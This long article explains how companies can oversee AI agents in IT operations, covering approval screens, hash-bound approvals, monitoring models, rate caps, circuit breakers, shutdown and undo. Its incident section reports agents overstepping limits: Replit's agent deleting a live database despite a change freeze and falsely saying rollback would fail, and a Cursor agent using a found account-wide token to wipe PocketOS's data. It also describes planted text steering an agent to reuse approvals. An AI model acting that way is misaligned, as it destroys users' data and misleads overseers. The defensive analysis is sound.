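| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

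Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The combined statement may have helped further, but its adjusted difference compared with the log ranges from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The analysis was exploratory and the volunteers came from social media, so the exact rates are unlikely to hold for network engineers.

Even with the best screen, people let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The screen also depends on a correct statement of the effect. Hossain and colleagues found that the software that has to identify these effects detected 89.2% of the violations in their test, so about one in nine would never have appeared on the approver's screen. They also cite earlier research in which an interface helped people find an agent's errors faster but gave them false confidence. A link from each claim to the original record, like the one to the supplier's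 email, at least makes checking quick.

### Tying the approval to one call

The engineer refuses the request, the agent proposes a rule for the single address, and she approves it. The gateway now has to ensure that her approval cannot authorise anything else. Podala Narasimha proposes a hash for this, a short fingerprint computed from data that changes if anyone alters the data. It could work as follows:

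1. The gateway suspends the call, writes its operation, target and arguments in a fixed order and format, and computes the hash.
2. When the engineer approves, the gateway stores the hash with her name, the ticket number and an expiry time.
3. Just before the call runs, the gateway computes the hash again. It lets the call through only if the hashes match, the approval is still valid and nobody has used it before.

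If planted text leads the agent to use the same approval for a rule on port 3389, which gives remote control of Windows machines, the gateway refuses because the hashes differ. Because each approval is single-use, the agent also can't repeat an approved restart before the approval expires.

A hash detects changes only in the data it covers. The command "python3 setup.py" stays the same when someone edits the script, so the gateway also has to hash the script's contents. The hash also does not capture the state of the systems. An engineer may approve a restart at 14:10 because of an error rate measured at 14:06, and by 14:30 the service may have recovered. The gateway should apply the policy rules again immediately before the call, including the rule that the error rate must have been measured within the last five minutes.

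The company needs one time limit for answering a request and another for using the approval. It might give a system owner two working days to answer an access request, and an on-call engineer five minutes to answer a restart request. In both cases, the agent could then have five minutes to act. If nobody answers in time, the gateway should refuse the request. Otherwise, an attacker could get a request approved by sending it when nobody is likely to answer, such as at three in the morning. The gateway should also pass the ticket to a technician and tell the agent to stop, or the agent may keep sending the same request.

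### Who approves, and how fast

The approver needs authority over the affected system and enough knowledge to judge the change. At the example company, system owners approve access grants, network engineers approve firewall changes and the on-call engineer approves restarts. Nobody approves their own request, a separation that some regulations also require. Approvers have to respond through a login that the agent cannot use, because anyone can write "approved by the finance director" in a ticket.

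In Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, a Standard User can request an action, but only an Administrator can approve it. The server enforces this even if the screen shows an active button. Administrators can also edit the agent's connectors and response plans, so a company that wanted its finance manager to approve actions on the finance system would also have to let her reconfigure the agent. Administrators can request actions too, so the company should test whether the product lets them approve their own requests.

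Emergencies need a shorter path. The gateway could phone the on-call engineer, then a deputy after two minutes and the incident manager after five. One approval is enough, and the request shows only the agent's tool call, its effect and the number of earlier attempts. Someone other than the approver reviews the full record the next working day. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, recommends in *Streamlining change approval* that the regular process be fast enough for emergencies too. Staff then do not have to learn a second procedure during an outage.

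The earlier outage figures can be used to calculate how long an approver can take before the wait causes more loss than the approval prevents. For the first restart, the limit is about 19 seconds, so the company lets the agent act alone. After two failures, when a third restart is probably wrong, the limit is almost 27 minutes.

### The reviewers' workload

At four minutes a request, the company's choice of what to review leads to very different workloads:

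| What people review | Requests per month | Hours per month | What the company gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 2,230 | 149 | A person sees every call before it runs | Most of one full-time job; employees wait for routine unlocks |
| The company's own levels | 390 | 26 | System owners decide every access grant | Nobody checks unlocks, resets and installations in advance |
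| All restarts, firewall changes and deletions | 130 | 9 | Attention goes to actions that can stop the business or destroy data | Wrong access grants may go unnoticed for months |
| The same 130, plus a 10% sample of access grants | 160 | 11 | An estimate of how often grants are wrong | 270 grants a month take effect with no review |

The 130 actions include 30 restarts that the agent can make alone in an outage under the company's table, and 10 deletions that only technicians can make. The largest difference between the second and third settings is the 300 access grants, which add 20 hours. The company accepts the extra time because a grant can expose data permanently and the agent cannot judge business need.

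A company that reviews every request may never notice the 149 hours if its reviewers work quickly. In the experiment, volunteers who saw the short description spent a median of 16 seconds on each request and approved more than half of the unsafe ones. At that pace, reviewing all 2,230 requests would take only about ten hours. If a company adds reviews without adding staff, its reviewers are likely to miss errors.

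### How attention falls as requests rise

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. People also accept familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit, according to research cited by Hossain and colleagues. An agent's approval requests are prone to both problems because they look alike and are usually harmless.

The AI developer Anthropic has published large datasets on user approvals from Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe.

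The same article reports a more informative controlled test, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If those rates held at the invented company, one reviewer handling all 106 daily requests would have reviewed 50 by around midday. By the earlier estimate, a reviewer has to catch about 7% of wrong firewall changes for approval to be worthwhile, so a 5% catch rate is too low. If the network engineer also had to approve unlocks, her review of firewall changes might therefore no longer be worthwhile.

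The exact percentages may not be reliable, because Anthropic makes the automatic reviewer that it compared with the testers, and the testers worked in a test environment where their errors had no consequences for them. People performed much better in two other experiments. One is the study of approval screens. In the other, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. The results imply that participants who decided on each action individually stopped roughly 60% of this overreach.

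But errors were common in both of those experiments, and a reviewer who sees one every few minutes probably keeps looking for more. If 3% of the company's 40 monthly firewall changes are wrong, its engineers see about one bad request a month, which puts them closer to the position of Anthropic's testers.

Yan also found that fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. A second group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that was asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the resulting prompts. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. The groups' designs differed in several ways, so the study cannot isolate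 the cause, and reviewing 18 actions is hardly enough to tire anyone. Still, a company that replaces constant prompts with a long list of "ask" rules may only postpone the same quick approvals.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, but acknowledges that experienced users may also have harder tasks.

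Fatigue and lack of time may also lead users to switch approvals off. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), how closely software practitioners watched an agent depended on time and fatigue, as well as on how risky the task felt and how much they trusted the agent. In 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files, users had approved everything automatically.

Claude Code's users overwhelmingly do software engineering, and Anthropic warns that its findings may not apply elsewhere. A programmer follows one agent on a familiar project, can test its work and can usually undo an edit. A service desk approver gets unrelated requests from many tickets and cannot supervise by interrupting the agent, because a password reset finishes within seconds.

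The company therefore needs data from its own operations. The gateway already records how long each approver takes and how often she refuses. To measure d directly, the company can copy Anthropic's method and occasionally send an approver a clearly wrong request that the gateway will never carry out. Approvers should know that these tests happen, but not when. If an approver approves several test requests, the company should first check how many requests she receives overall.

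### What DORA found about change boards

The best-known evidence against formal approval predates AI agents. DORA's survey report *Accelerate* (2019) examined organisations that require an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes. Respondents from these organisations were 2.6 times more likely than others to be in the lowest group for software delivery. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. DORA suggests that slow approvals lead teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches.

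A 2018 book from the same programme, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, concludes more bluntly that external approval is worse than having no approval process.

The survey design does not support such a strong claim. DORA questioned people at one point in time and analysed correlations, so an organisation may have introduced a board because its changes kept failing. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, and they were probably more familiar with modern delivery methods than the average IT department. Part of the link also almost follows from the definitions, because the lowest group is defined partly by slow delivery, and waiting for a board is slow. The report's scale for failed changes has six bands, the lowest from 0% to 15%, so a board that cut failures from 12% to 6% would leave an organisation in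 the same band.

The findings also concern changes that people make to software. An agent may make more changes, and less predictable ones, than the engineers in the survey. An engineer who proposes a change usually knows the system and has to answer for the result, whereas an agent may have misread a ticket. These differences are a good reason to keep some review, but a weaker reason to use a board, because more changes also mean a longer queue. A board that met weekly would have about ten of the company's firewall changes on each agenda, and its members might know little about any of them.

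DORA still recommends approval by a colleague on the same team, supported by automated tests, with extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. The company's network engineer, who knows the firewall and answers the same day, fits that advice better than a board would. DORA also found that respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, so publishing who approves what, and how quickly, may be worthwhile in itself.

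### Pull requests and whole plans

A pull request is a proposed edit to a stored file that someone must accept before it takes effect. If the company keeps its firewall rules in such a file, the agent can propose an edit without permission to change the firewall itself. Automated tests run before the engineer reviews the edit, she sees the old and new lines side by side, and she can undo the change by restoring the earlier version. This takes about as much of her time as an approval gate but gives her better information. Pull requests do not work for restarts or password resets, which are not edits to a file. Podala Narasimha, who recommends pull requests wherever possible, notes that a manipulated agent can still propose a subtly harmful edit, and that only the quality of the review protects against it.

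Approving a whole plan saves more time. To repair a failed VPN, an agent might propose to renew a certificate, restart the VPN service and, if that fails, switch to the backup. The engineer then makes one decision instead of up to three. She can also see how the steps combine, which would help with cases like the password reset and new phone described earlier.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People apparently read plans more closely, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous, so the 39% rejection rate does not measure how many harmful plans they catch.

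The drawback of approving a plan in advance is that the agent often has to revise it after the first result. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends keeping the approved boundaries in place during these revisions. To enforce them, the gateway can store a hash of every call in the approved plan and send any change that doesn't match back to the engineer. Plans that contain "investigate and fix as needed" do not qualify because that step specifies no call to hash.

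### Sampling after the fact

Reviewing a sample of completed actions delays nobody, but it can't prevent harm from the actions reviewed. It also often misses rare errors. Suppose 6 of the 300 monthly access grants are wrong. A random 10% sample misses all 6 in about 53% of months, and by the time a reviewer finds one, the employee may already have read the files.

Sampling suits the 600 software installations better, because a technician can remove a program. Checking 5% of them would take two hours a month. The company should choose the sample at random after the installations have run, so that neither the agent nor a requester can tell in advance which ones will be checked. It can later use the results as evidence for raising or lowering an autonomy level.

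### A second model as reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second model that checks the agent's calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, including 8.5% of harmless calls, and a slower check then reconsiders what the filter blocked. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees. The results for harmful actions come from several tests:

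| Reviewer | Harmful actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 dangerous commands, one per tester | 86.4% |
| Model, August 2026 article | The same 1,053 commands | 11% |
| Model, earlier article | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Model, earlier article | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Model, after improvements | Artificial attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 7% |

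The 17% rate is the most relevant result for everyday mistakes, but also the least certain. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In the direct comparison, the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the model let through, which shows how little a tired human adds.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore cannot lead it to a bad decision, and text planted in a log does not reach it directly. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent.

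That weakness matters more on a service desk, where a model that treats the ticket as consent will approve an impostor's request. The company should give the reviewing model facts from its own systems, such as the result of the identity check, and have it treat the ticket's text as an unverified claim.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The invented company could follow that advice and use a second model to check the 1,810 monthly actions that the agent performs alone. The network engineer would still decide on all 40 firewall changes. Approvers already see 390 of the other actions, and technicians carry out the remaining 30 (10 deletions, and 20 unlocks or resets for administrator and security accounts). If the second model wrongly stopped 0.4% of the 1,810 actions, technicians would receive about seven extra requests a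 month, or half an hour's work.

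## Limiting and undoing damage

An agent can follow every rule and still do harm, as in the earlier case of a program that keeps failing because of its database. Suppose the order system's database is overloaded during a declared outage, and all four enforcement points allow a restart. Restarting the order system drops the working sessions and sends the database a burst of new connections, which makes the outage worse. Podala Narasimha treats such runaway repairs as a separate threat class and proposes containing them with rate limits, budgets and circuit breakers.

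The invented company's limit of two restarts per service is not enough if all 12 services on its list use the same database. A database fault could make them all fail at once, and the agent could then restart each of them twice. None of those 24 permitted restarts would fix the database. The policy engine cannot detect the common cause, because it evaluates one call at a time. The company therefore needs limits that reduce the harm before anyone realises the agent is wrong.

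### Trying a change on a few machines

A dry run is the easiest check and can reveal a misspelled name or a target list that is much too long. But a dry run of the restart would find no problem, because the hosting platform would accept the command.

The next step is to apply the change to a small share of the machines, often called a canary, and wait. In an example from Bilal and colleagues, a service slows down after a software release. The agent may propose switching off the new feature, but the change must first pass policy checks. It then goes out as a canary with rollback triggers, which are conditions set in advance for reversing it.

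The health check after the change should measure the signal that triggered the agent, which in the outage was the 38% of requests that failed. Checking only whether the order system is running is not enough, because a restarted program can run without reaching its database. In *STRATUS*, a study of agents that repair cloud services, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) combine three checks that they consider weak individually: whether the alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed, and whether the system's components are healthy. The agent must also be unable to edit the signal, because otherwise closing the alert would count as a repair.

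### A faulty fix for 5,000 laptops

Suppose employees complain that the VPN keeps disconnecting. The agent finds that a new version of the VPN program fixes the problem on one laptop and decides to install it on all 5,000. The program is on the permitted list, so the agent doesn't need approval. But the company rated the risk of an installation on the assumption that a mistake would affect one computer, and a mistake repeated on 5,000 laptops would affect everyone.

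The new version of the program has a fault that disables the network connection on an older laptop model. The company has 400 of these laptops, or 8% of the total. If the agent installs the new version everywhere at once, all 400 go offline. Technicians cannot repair them remotely, and the repairs take 45 minutes each, or 300 hours in total.

Now suppose the agent has to start with 50 laptops chosen at random, and the rollout stops if at least 2% of them fail, which is one laptop. The batch contains four of the older laptops on average, so the repairs take about three hours. There is a 1.5% chance that the batch contains none of the older laptops and the rollout continues to the other 4,950. Including that case, the fault breaks an average of 10 laptops instead of 400.

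The first batch gives less protection against rarer faults:

| Laptops broken if the fix goes everywhere at once | Chance that a first batch of 50 shows no failure | Average number broken with the first batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (20%) | Under 0.01% | 10 |
| 400 (8%) | 1.5% | 10 |
| 100 (2%) | 36% | 37 |
| 50 (1%) | 60% | 31 |

If the first batch happened to miss the older model, about 40 laptops in a second batch of 500 would break, and the rollout would stop there. But a fault that affects 1% of laptops would cause only about five failures in 500, below the 2% limit, so the rollout would continue. If the company is not willing to lose 50 laptops, it has to set a lower limit for the later batches.

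These figures assume that the laptops are chosen at random. If the agent started with the IT department, where everyone has a new model, the batch would show no failures. The company also has to count a missing report as a failure, because a laptop that has lost its connection cannot report a problem.

Some laptops will fail for unrelated reasons. If 0.5% do so during any test period, a harmless update would trigger the stop in about 22% of rollouts. A technician then has to check one laptop and restart the rollout, which takes far less time than 300 hours of repairs.

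### Caps and circuit breakers

A staged rollout protects the company only if the agent uses one. In the VPN example it might simply install the program on one laptop after another, as it does for ordinary requests. A cap on the number of changes catches this. The company can base its caps on the normal volume of work, with 168 working hours in a month:

| Action | Average per working hour | Cap for all targets | Cap for one target |
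|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock, ordinary account | 4.8 | 20 an hour | Three a day |
| Password reset, ordinary account | 2.3 | 10 an hour | One a day |
| Software installation | 3.6 | 15 an hour | Two a day |
| Restart in a declared outage | Varies | Four per incident | Two per incident |

The cap on installations would stop the unplanned rollout after 15 laptops, probably including one or two of the older model. The cap of four restarts per incident would prevent the other 20 restarts in the database example. The caps for single targets catch a different mistake, such as an agent repeatedly reinstalling a program on the same laptop.

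A cap that resets every hour would only slow the agent down. At 15 installations an hour, the agent would still reach 120 laptops in a working day. Reaching a cap should therefore trip a circuit breaker that stops the agent until a person has found the cause.

The breaker should also respond to signs of trouble even at low volumes. For example, the company could set it to stop the agent after three failed health checks in an hour or five denied calls in ten minutes. A burst of denials may mean that someone has renamed a tool, or that planted text is making the agent try one forbidden operation after another. The gateway has to keep these counts, as it does for restarts.

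The breaker usually needs to stop only one kind of action. If installations go wrong, the agent can still unlock accounts for employees who need it. Five denials are a reason to stop all actions, because they cast doubt on the agent and not only on one program.

With tight limits, legitimate requests may exceed a cap on a busy Monday and go to technicians. An attacker could also cause this by flooding the service desk with tickets. This failure is still preferable, because a queue of locked accounts is easier to fix than 400 laptops without a network connection.

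### Shutting the agent off

When the whole agent has to be stopped, the on-call engineer should make the gateway refuse all of its calls and disable its accounts on the systems behind the gateway, because telling the agent to stop is as unreliable as any other instruction in a prompt. The engineer needs a way to cut off this access that doesn't depend on the platform the agent runs on.

Disabling the agent doesn't stop work it has already handed to another system. If the agent gave the laptop management system a list of 5,000 installations, that system will keep working through it. The shut-off procedure therefore has to cancel queued jobs. It also has to cover half-finished changes. If the agent is disabled after removing an old firewall rule but before adding its replacement, people are cut off, so the engineer needs a list of open changes and the undo plan for each one.

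The company should rehearse all this, preferably during working hours, and measure the time between the decision to stop and the agent's last action. A rehearsal may show that the only administrator with the necessary rights is on holiday. It also tests whether technicians can take over the agent's work. The agent performs about 86 actions a day on its own. At four minutes each, these would add nearly six hours of work a day, and technicians who haven't unlocked an account by hand for a year will probably need longer.

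### What can be undone

Stopping the agent prevents further harm but leaves the earlier changes in place. There are several ways to reverse or offset them:

| Method | How it works | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Save a copy of the earlier state and restore it | Restore yesterday's firewall settings | Everyone's changes since the copy are lost |
| Inverse operation | Carry out the opposite operation | Remove an employee from a group | She has already read the files |
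| Compensating action | Take a new action that reduces the harm | Replace a leaked password | The intruder may already have used it |

Restoring a snapshot is simple but can erase good changes made since it was taken. If an engineer blocked an attacker at noon, restoring that morning's firewall settings lets the attacker back in. An inverse operation affects only the agent's own change, but multiple changes usually have to be undone in reverse order. For example, if the agent created a group and then gave it access to a folder, it has to withdraw the access before it deletes the group.

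Some actions cannot be undone. Nobody can make a recipient forget a secret, and a recalled email may already have been read or forwarded. A company can at least delay such actions. Holding the agent's outgoing emails for five minutes gives a person or a filter time to stop them, though the delay only helps if one of them checks the emails.

Delay works particularly well for deletions. Since November 2025, AWS customers have been able to recover a deleted storage volume (a virtual disk) within a period they choose (*Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes*, 2025). The volume returns with its permissions and encryption status. Restoring from a snapshot would lose everything written after the snapshot was taken.

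The retention period has to be longer than it takes to notice a mistake. In the invented company's table, noticing a mistaken storage deletion takes days or weeks, so a recycle bin that empties after 48 hours would often lose the data before anyone noticed. Thirty days would cover most cases, and the company could then reconsider reserving deletions for technicians.

The agent must not control the backups. If the same account can delete a disk and empty the recycle bin, two mistaken or manipulated calls can remove both copies. Shortening the retention period has the same effect but looks like a harmless settings change. The backups should therefore be kept under a separate account for which the agent has no credentials. The company also has to restore a backup from time to time, since an untested one may be incomplete. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks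 before release*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work.

### Agents that reverse failed repairs

STRATUS, by Chen and colleagues, divides the work of handling a failure among four agents. One detects the failure and another diagnoses it, and neither may change anything. A mitigation agent attempts a repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. Ordinary code decides which agent runs next.

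The system first gives the failure a severity score:

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service commitments and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive and express how much each counts. If the whole system is down, the score is infinite. Each repair then works like a database transaction, which either takes effect completely or leaves no trace:

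1. The mitigation agent records the current state and its score.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. It calculates the score again. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

In one example, moving programs off a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the system keeps the change. In another, a repair with a defective program version raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. Each attempt therefore leaves the score the same or lower, so no series of attempts can leave it higher than it was at the start.

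This guarantee depends on an undo that restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS keeps a list of the agent's changes and reverses them from last to first. If it cannot reverse an action, it rejects the action or replaces it with a reversible one, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when a change affects an application's own data or an outside system, and that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

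The guarantee also does not cover harm that occurs before an undo. Customers still experience the rise from 15 to 30, even though the final score does not reflect it. The score also leaves out lost and disclosed data. A repair counts as acceptable even when the score stays the same, so meeting the rule limits harm but does not establish that the change helped. STRATUS uses the three health checks described above to decide whether the failure is over.

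Chen and colleagues tested the system on AIOpsLab, a benchmark that creates faults in simulated cloud services. Its 13 repair problems came out as follows with the model GPT-4o:

| System | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| STRATUS, repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| AIOpsLab's own agent | 6 of 13 | 223 seconds |

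Repeated attempts helped little unless the failed ones were undone first. According to the study, this is because a failed repair often makes the system harder to fix. The study tested only thirteen problems and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so its success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The comparison between the versions is more useful because they all used the same model.

On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, but eight problems had a shortcut. When the agent restarted the failing programs, the simulated fault disappeared because the test software no longer recognised them. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work for lasting faults such as a wrong configuration. An agent that learned from such tests to restart first would make the same mistake as in the database example.

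STRATUS allows nine retries, and it used at least five in more than 30% of the AIOpsLab problems. A breaker that stopped all repairs after two attempts would have prevented some of its successes. But STRATUS tries different repairs from a restored state, whereas the invented company's limit applies to repeating the same restart. The company could keep that limit and allow more attempts for repairs that differ from one another and have a tested undo. It would also have to consider time, because STRATUS took an average of 13.5 minutes, longer than the ten minutes the company needs to find an approver.

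Later research moves more of the checking out of the model. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a design in which agents can build repairs only from seven basic operations. Separate code checks each proposal's scope and looks for conflicts. If it rejects a proposal, it returns the reason so that the planning agent can try again, up to three times. Another agent then reviews the accepted plan. Limiting agents to these operations is safer than giving them a command line, but the planning agent can still choose the wrong operation, as in the restart example.

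*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a pilot study of agents that configure networks, found that higher-level tools with built-in transactions made the agents more reliable but didn't change how often they damaged other customers' connections. The agents tended to abandon tasks they could not finish, and the network kept customers separate whatever the agent did. The study had only 4 to 20 runs per setting and could not separate the effect of transactions from that of the other improvements. Still, it is a reason not to rely on undo alone. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, notes that the evidence for practices such as rolling back an agent's actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

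### Deletions at Replit, Amazon and PocketOS

Accidents in live systems have mostly become public through social media posts and press reports. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI, and its count doesn't measure how often such accidents happen, which would also require the number of agents in use. The cases at Replit, Amazon and PocketOS have enough published detail to identify missing controls. All three involve coding agents, whose users give them much wider access than a service desk agent needs. Azure SRE Agent's mistaken shutdown of a virtual machine is closer to IT operations, but Microsoft's post describes it only briefly.

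In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced it. The agent could also write to the production database while working on development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. Replit also announced better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

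The severity of the incident is disputed. The Stack regards it as largely a social media storm, partly because Lemkin accepted the agent's claim about the rollback, although Masad said that users could restore a whole project with one click. The cause is also uncertain. The agent wrote that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is only more generated text and can't replace an investigation, which Masad promised, according to NDTV. For other companies, the false claim about the rollback may be the most useful detail. Whether a change can be undone is best checked in the backup system, since someone who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed.

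In the second case, the Financial Times reported in 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agent decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and AWS has not published its internal report. One of the sources said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention".

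Amazon blames user error, in this case a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to analyse their AWS costs, in one of 39 regions. The Stack quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

The two accounts are largely compatible. The role granted too many permissions, and the agent apparently used them without anyone checking the change. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same interruption, but that doesn't show a person would have chosen to delete the system. Amazon also did more than correct the role, and now requires peer review for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

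Whether there was a second incident is disputed. A senior employee told the Financial Times that AI tools had been involved in two recent outages. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but it made a narrower claim in a statement to Reuters, quoted by The Decoder, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

The third case is better documented because the hosting provider published its own account. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted PocketOS's production database and backups on 24 April 2026 with a single call to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and some rental companies could no longer find the bookings of customers who had come to collect their cars.

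The agent was working in a staging environment when it ran into a credentials problem, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) reports that the agent used a long-lived, account-wide token it had found on a developer's machine. The request, which Abdelwahab published in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, contains one operation, "volumeDelete", and the identifier of one volume. A gateway could easily have blocked this request, but the agent sent it directly to Railway.

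Besides the excessive permissions, two recovery controls were missing. The backups were on the same volume as the data, and Railway kept volumes for 48 hours after deletion through its website but not through its API, where deletion was immediate. This behaviour was documented. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer, who had apparently lost a volume on 13 April, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to API deletions.

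Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover its data from the previous few months, but Tom's Hardware later reported that the company had got its data back. Responsibility is also disputed. The founder, Jer Crane, blames Railway more than Cursor, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway's change supports part of his criticism, because a delay would have made the deletion reversible whatever the agent's reason. But PocketOS had left a token that controlled its whole account within the agent's reach, and it had no recent backup outside Railway.

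## Widening and withdrawing autonomy on evidence

Replit, Amazon and Railway tightened their rules only after an agent had done damage. A company would rather find out earlier that an agent has too much freedom, and it also loses time and money if a reliable agent has too little. The invented company estimated its first autonomy levels because a new agent has no record. It now needs one rule for promoting an action to a higher level and another for demoting it as evidence comes in.

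### From watching to acting alone

Companies usually raise an action's autonomy one level at a time. While the agent only observes, the company checks whether it reads tickets and logs correctly. When it starts to advise, technicians still do the work, and the company compares the agent's proposals with what they did. At the approval level, the agent carries out the action itself once a person approves it, so the company can also check whether it notices problems such as a failed restart. If that goes well too, the agent may act without approval.

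Azure SRE Agent has only two modes, so the procedure is shorter. Microsoft advises customers to start in Review, observe the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch to Autonomous for the triggers whose recommendations they always approve. This has the advantage of widening autonomy one trigger at a time, based on the customer's own cases. But Microsoft does not specify how many cases to observe, and some triggers fire only three times in two weeks. Microsoft also does not say whether a good record could ever justify Autonomous mode for production incidents or security alerts.

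### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent gets a share p of its actions wrong, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n trials without an error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the error rate is lower than p. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 63% after three clean trials, 7.2% after 40 and 1% after 299. When n is large, the bound after n clean trials is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut*, the pilot study of agents that configure networks, uses this approximation to plan further tests. Its target is for agents to damage other customers' connections in no more than about one run in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 clean runs to establish. Its largest group had 20 runs, all free of damage,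 which is compatible with a damage rate of up to 14%.

For the invented company, the bound works out as follows:

| Action | Per month | Upper bound after one clean month | Time needed for 299 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocks, ordinary accounts | 800 | 0.4% | 8 working days |
| Access grants | 300 | 1.0% | One month |
| Production restarts | 80 | 3.7% | Nearly four months |
| Firewall changes | 40 | 7.2% | Seven and a half months |
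| Storage deletions | 10 | 26% | About two and a half years |

Evidence builds up fastest for the actions that need it least. The gap is even wider if the company replaces the 1% figure with the error rate below which approval is not worth its cost, (c + w) / (L × d) in the earlier formula. For unlocks that rate is 5.6%, which takes 52 clean trials to show, and the agent completes them within two working days. For firewall changes it is 0.33%, which takes about 900 clean trials, or almost two years. Storage deletions have to match a technician's 0.2% error rate, which would take about 1,500 clean deletions, or twelve and a half years.

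Observation alone therefore cannot justify autonomy for rare and dangerous actions. The agent could delete 299 disks on a test system in a day, but that would test only the situations its testers had thought of. Reducing the possible loss is more effective. If a recycle bin reduces the cost of a wrong deletion from $500,000 to $5,000, a 2% error rate costs an average of $100 per deletion instead of $10,000, and the company can accept weaker evidence before granting autonomy.

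The trial can continue after an error, but the error must stay in the count. With one error, the company needs 473 trials to reach the 1% bound, and with two it needs 628. Resetting the count to zero after each error is a mistake, because even a poor agent will eventually get a long run of clean trials by luck. An agent that is wrong 7.2% of the time needs about 260 trials on average to get 40 clean ones in a row.

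### Why approvals are weak evidence

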